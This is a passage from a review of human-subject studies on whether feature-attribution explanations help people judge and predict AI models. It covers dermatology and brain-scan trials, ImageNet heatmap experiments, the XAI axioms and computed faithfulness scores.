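The attributions in the studies above probably did little to make predictions easier to check. Someone who sees the positive words of a beer review highlighted still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind at the end. Highlighting a patch on a bird's wing doesn't help someone who doesn't know what that species' wing should look like. The fraud analysts had six more things to read, which took extra seconds and brought no measurable improvement. None of these studies varied the effort needed to check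 a prediction, so their results are consistent with the theory but don't test it.

In a maze, a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall also proves that the answer is right. Most prediction tasks have no such proof, and an attribution doesn't provide one, because even a perfectly faithful attribution can accompany a wrong prediction. If the theory is right, attributions should help most when evidence is slow to find but quick to judge, such as when a doctor searches a large scan for a small abnormality.

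### Heatmaps in medical diagnosis

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model classified ten of them correctly. Everyone given the model's prediction also saw its confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

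| Added to the prediction | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

As in the loan example, the more an explanation helped when the model was right, the more it hurt when the model was wrong, and overall accuracy rose because the model was usually right. Adding a heatmap hardly changed the effect of showing the prediction alone, but adding a written explanation lowered accuracy significantly more when the model was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, advice with a heatmap would stop helping once the model's accuracy fell below about 62%. Even with the good model, people's average accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 75.8%, while the model alone scored 83.3%.

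Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% can't fall much. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for their explanation, since a larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the model was.

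*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article about the published study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the 2025 version of the study, the prediction alone added 25.8 points and the written explanation added 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps, unlike the prediction alone, significantly raised the doctors' confidence.

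Wrong AI advice may mislead radiologists too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with both advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The article suggests that radiologists may need to record their own reading before they see the AI's. In the dermatology study, however, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy once people had received the same information.

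Hospitals that evaluate heatmaps by asking doctors whether they trust them would learn little about whether the heatmaps help doctors catch wrong predictions. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. Greater trust improves decisions only if it leads doctors to accept more correct advice without accepting too much wrong advice.

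An explanation that merely persuades doctors to accept a model's advice may still be worthwhile in some clinics. If the model is good and doctors reject much of its correct advice, persuading them could improve the average result, even though they would also accept more errors. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart recordings. They made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the advice raised their accuracy by only 2 points. Ignoring the advice was more common and more harmful than following it wrongly.

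### Annotations on brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a news item from October, seems to show a clearer benefit. It describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

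The main result is that correct, annotated advice multiplied readers' odds of being right by 1.84 compared with no AI. If readers were right 75% of the time on their own, that would raise their accuracy to about 85%. Because the comparison is with no AI, this odds ratio includes the benefit of being told the right answer. It also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly summarised the same trial two years earlier, as it had the same number of readers and scans and the same three conditions. Its abstract reports that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. The theory of checking costs predicts this, since an annotation can direct a reader to a small bleed that is hard to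 find but easier to confirm. However, the annotations did not significantly shorten reading times.

Neither the abstract nor Yesil's report says that an attribution method produced the annotations. In medical studies, "explainable AI" often means something other than feature attribution. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a chest X-ray study in which the "feature-based" explanations were boxes from a simulated AI tool. A box around a suspected bleed shows a radiologist where to look, but a faithful heatmap may highlight areas outside the bleed, or a hospital's tag, if the model relied on them. The brain-scan result therefore supports marking suspected findings for doctors. It would support attributions only if their heatmaps located the findings equally well.

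## Whether formal properties and computed scores predict human results

A hospital or lender can test only a few explanations on its staff, so it needs a way to narrow down the candidates. Axioms and computed scores could do this if the methods that do well on them also helped people more. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing existing attribution methods, which differ in many ways at once, and by deliberately worsening a single property of one kind of explanation.

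### Judging an image classifier's labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople pictures with an image classifier's chosen label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate network that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures from the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the picture being judged.

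The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, or from only its 120 dog breeds. A third were *adversarial*, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail. About two thirds of all the labels were wrong. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
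| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object (control) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the control maps. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, similar pictures and Extremal Perturbation were significantly worse than confidence alone.

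The dog result depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on unaltered dog pictures in their usual proportions, where most labels are right. People were then most accurate when shown similar pictures, at 82.9%. This was the only display with which they exceeded the classifier's 81.1%, which comes from accepting every label above a fixed confidence. People with explanations tended to accept more labels, but the control group did not. As in the dermatology study, accepting more labels raises accuracy when most labels are right and lowers it when most are wrong.

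Eleven machine-learning researchers repeated the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain it.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether computed scores predicted how well people did with each heatmap. They used the pointing game and two measures of the heatmap's overlap with a box drawn around the object. The correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, and Baer and colleagues suggest that they simply recognised what was in the picture.

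These correlations would probably have been low even if the scores were useful, because accuracy on a picture could be calculated from as few as two people's answers. The scores also measure overlap with an object, not faithfulness to the classifier. The study could not test the axioms, because Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot in which the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

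An older experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), supports the same conclusion. Fifty people used maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to judge which of two concepts mattered more to the model. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the right answer, the other's did not. Later evidence on heatmaps is mixed. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), lists three studies, including one by Nguyen and colleagues, in which adding heatmaps to confidence scores did not help.

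### Learning to predict three classifiers

Colin and colleagues (2022) compared more methods and measured how well people learned to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed results from the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each display in each scenario. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures without heatmaps.

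In one scenario, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, a classifier separated the leaves of two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet images of red foxes and kit foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table shows each method's Utility, which is the accuracy of people who saw its explanations relative to that of people who saw none. Bold marks a significant gain.

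| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a classifier's output. With Grad-CAM, they were right about the husky classifier 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without heatmaps. But the best method changed with the scenario, and none helped with foxes.

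Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the image features the classifier uses. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark broad regions, which suits a snowy background but hides the veins and edges of a leaf. The plain gradient marks fine detail but breaks a broad background into scattered specks. SmoothGrad reduces this speckling and was the only method with significant gains in both scenarios. The suggestion fits the results, but the study did not test it separately.

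### Faithful heatmaps that do not help

Colin and colleagues found no evidence in the deletion scores that unfaithful heatmaps explained the failure on foxes. On huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. Insertion scores were no better at predicting usefulness, and neither was *μFidelity*, which measures whether the attribution scores of random groups of pixels track the change in output when those pixels are removed.

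Colin and colleagues describe the relation between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. With only six methods per scenario, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. A moderate link therefore remains possible, but the data give developers no reason to expect the method with the best deletion score to help users most.

Simplicity did not reliably predict usefulness either. Colin and colleagues measured it by how much each heatmap could be compressed as an image file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for husky images, but the result for leaf images was inconclusive, and the fox heatmaps were not unusually complex.

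They favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features of that part matter. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the reader must guess whether the classifier responds to their width, shape or colour. By contrast, when a heatmap of a husky image highlights a patch of snow, the reader needs no further explanation.

To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method highlighted and measured how similar they looked across the two classes. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, from 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. The researchers suggest that heatmaps stop helping once the regions look too similar. However, the regions that Integrated Gradients highlighted on leaves had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any for foxes, yet those heatmaps significantly helped people,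 which does not fit a fixed threshold. The three scenarios also used different pictures and more than one network, so something else may explain part of the difference.

### The same results beside the axioms

Colin and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison of their scores with the axioms, though they did not make one themselves. Grad-CAM satisfies none of the six axioms and had the highest Utility on huskies and wolves, 1.34. Integrated Gradients satisfies all six and scored 1.15, which was not significantly better than no explanation. On leaves, the plain gradient, which violates sensitivity (a), scored 1.13, and Integrated Gradients scored 1.11. SmoothGrad, the most consistent method, violates sensitivity (a) and completeness.

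These results do not show that satisfying the axioms makes a method worse for users. The comparison covers only six methods, and the difference on leaves is about one percentage point of accuracy. Grad-CAM's maps show smooth patches while those from Integrated Gradients show specks, so Grad-CAM's advantage on huskies may come entirely from appearance. Colin and colleagues' formula for the plain gradient drops the sign, so it also violates linearity.

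Some axioms may also not help people when the scores are shown as a heatmap. Completeness makes the scores add up to a meaningful total, but people don't add up the brightness of thousands of pixels. Completeness could matter more in a bar chart of three loan features, where the reader can do the sum.

### Questionnaires, tests and computed scores disagree

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires, tests of ability and seven computed scores to evaluate the same heatmaps. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME maps for three pictures from each of 12 classes. After seeing each class's maps, they estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and guessed which of six further pictures it had labelled correctly.

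| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong guesses about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME or guided backpropagation. For single pictures, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not guided backpropagation, and all three groups did poorly, given that guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven computed scores. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods.

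The difference in people's results may come partly from how the heatmaps were displayed. Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clear copy of the picture, but LIME's map had only a faint copy and guided backpropagation's had none. However, they showed the original picture directly above every map. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether any of the methods helped.

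Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided backpropagation would be a risky choice, because its maps hardly change when the model's weights are randomised. A method can therefore rank first on several popular scores and still fail one of the few tests that can rule out a method.

They also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates for classes with better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people made better estimates for classes where a larger share of the heatmap was inside the box. But with LIME, people made worse estimates for classes with better insertion scores, and with both Grad-CAM and LIME, they made better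 estimates for classes with less stable heatmaps.

These links are less certain than the published significance tests imply. Each score has only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between classes. If people happened to find a few classes easy, any score that was high for those classes would appear to predict success. One of the supposedly surprising results may also come from reading a score in the wrong direction. Kares and colleagues treat a low *sparseness* value as meaning a concise map, but in Quantus, the software library they used, a higher value means the map is more concentrated. Under that definition, more concise maps went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as one would expect.

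Computed scores for other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared common scores for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings of their quality. The correlations were generally small and varied by dataset, and combining several scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The study is weaker evidence about usefulness, because people's ratings of an explanation can differ from how well they perform with it.

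### Making explanations wrong on purpose

Comparisons between methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in appearance and complexity. An experiment can isolate it by changing only how correct the explanations are. Deliberately wrong explanations made people's decisions worse in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues review, and in similar experiments with architectural styles and logic puzzles.

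Those experiments compared sound explanations with clearly bad ones, whereas the differences between methods in computed scores are usually much smaller. The experiments also measured decisions made with AI help, so people may have done worse because they trusted the wrong advice, not because they misunderstood the model.

Baer and colleagues (2026) instead tested four levels of correctness. Their 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's answers in the task described earlier, where a heatmap shows which part of a curve to check for a peak or a valley. Fully correct heatmaps covered the whole peak or valley. The others were shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Everything else about the heatmaps stayed the same.

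Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons, using the 10-point margin described earlier.

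| Comparison | Difference, in points | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

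This is the best evidence that correctness can affect understanding, because nothing else differed between the groups. All three reductions would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests.

Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation for the flat part of the curve is that people with 70% correct heatmaps were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so scores had little room to fall. A further drop of 10 points would have put the next group well below chance. The last comparison therefore shows that both groups learned very little, not that people tolerate errors of that size.

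A common localisation score would have sorted these heatmaps badly. That score divides the overlap of two regions by the total area they cover together, and often counts a heatmap as correct if the result is above 0.5. For two regions of equal size that share a fraction c, it equals

$$\frac{c}{2-c}.$$

A 70% correct heatmap scores 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 and passes, as does a perfect one, but people's accuracy differed by 14.6 points between the two. People did about as well with a 55% correct heatmap as with the 70% version, even though the 55% version scores 0.38 and fails.

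### Who benefited from correct explanations

The 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but few scored close to that. Twenty-three got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many of the others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. Lower correctness thus seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmaps, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

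People who predicted the AI's output accurately did not always describe its rule accurately. Among the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two described no pattern in the curve. These 11 may have learned a trick without understanding the rule, or they may have understood it but struggled to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people mentioned only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it, so the display may have confused them.

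Ratings were a poor substitute for the test. Of the people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those shown 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of those shown 55% correct heatmaps, although the accuracy of both groups was close to chance. Five ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy in the fully correct group (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero in the other groups. If a company asks its users whether they understand a model, some could therefore say they do when they have learned almost nothing about it.

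The experiment had no group that saw the curves without a heatmap, so we cannot tell whether the 70% and 55% versions misled people or were just useless. It also used no real model or attribution method. The simulated AI was always right, so a correct heatmap described both the AI and the task. If a real model relied on a hospital's tag, a faithful heatmap would be right about the model but wrong about the disease, and nobody knows whether people would respond to it in the same way. Real methods also make errors other than a sideways shift.

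### Different tasks need different properties

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might not rank explanations correctly for every task. Nofshin and colleagues tested this in 2024 by constructing attributions with chosen properties, first on simulated users and then on 156 people. One version was made only to be as faithful as possible. The others were as faithful as possible while also being sparse (few non-zero scores), robust (scores that hardly change between similar inputs), or both.

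Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose a lender's model uses only savings for some applicants and only credit history for others. A faithful explanation has to differ between the two groups, but a robust one has to give both groups similar attribution scores, so it describes neither exactly.

People checking whether a model had used a forbidden feature did significantly better with the most faithful explanations than with any of the others. The feature's influence was often small, and a simplified explanation could set it to zero. An auditor checking whether a model uses nationality at all should therefore avoid a chart that hides small scores.

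The simulations favoured robust explanations for predicting the effect of a change, but across all participants, robust explanations were significantly better only than sparse ones. The participants' written strategies suggest that this advantage may have come from people ignoring the explanations. Many people given robust explanations worked out the rule from the practice examples instead. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that these explanations may have been easier to ignore because they never changed.

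In the simulations, sparse explanations worked better for predicting the model's output when users could combine only two scores. The researchers added time pressure to create a similar limit for people. Results for the four versions did not differ significantly across all participants, but the better-performing half did better with sparse explanations than with the most faithful ones.

The results for the better half of each condition need caution because each half was only about five people, and the researchers chose them by the same score they then compared. The finding about forbidden features is firmer because it held for everyone. It is also easy to explain, since people cannot detect a feature that the chart leaves out.

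### Axioms that nobody has tested separately

None of the studies reviewed here varied implementation invariance or completeness alone and measured the effect on people. Nofshin and colleagues cite earlier experiments that varied the length, complexity or faithfulness of explanations, but none of these properties is an axiom. Their own measure of faithfulness is related to completeness. For models with numerical outputs, it checks whether the scores, multiplied by the features, add up to the output, but it does this for many nearby inputs, while completeness applies to one input at a time.

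Computed scores cannot show whether people can use an explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe evaluations that measure faithfulness by completeness, comparing the sum of the attribution scores with the change in the model's output. Methods that satisfy the completeness axiom pass these evaluations automatically, even if people cannot use the result.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues came closest to testing completeness with people. When they set negative scores to zero, people predicted the model's output less accurately than with signed bars. But the change also removed the evidence against each prediction, which had made the output easy to guess. A cleaner test would lengthen every bar by 50%. This would break completeness but keep the bars' direction and order, so any loss of accuracy would come from the wrong total.

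To test whether implementation invariance matters to users, researchers could use the two small networks from the earlier counterexample, which compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores. One group of participants would learn from the first network's scores, such as 1.5 and −0.5 for one input, and the other group from the second network's, which are 2 and −1 for that input. Both groups would then try to predict the same outputs. If they did equally well, the violation would not matter for that task, though it could still matter to a refused applicant who expects consistent reasons.
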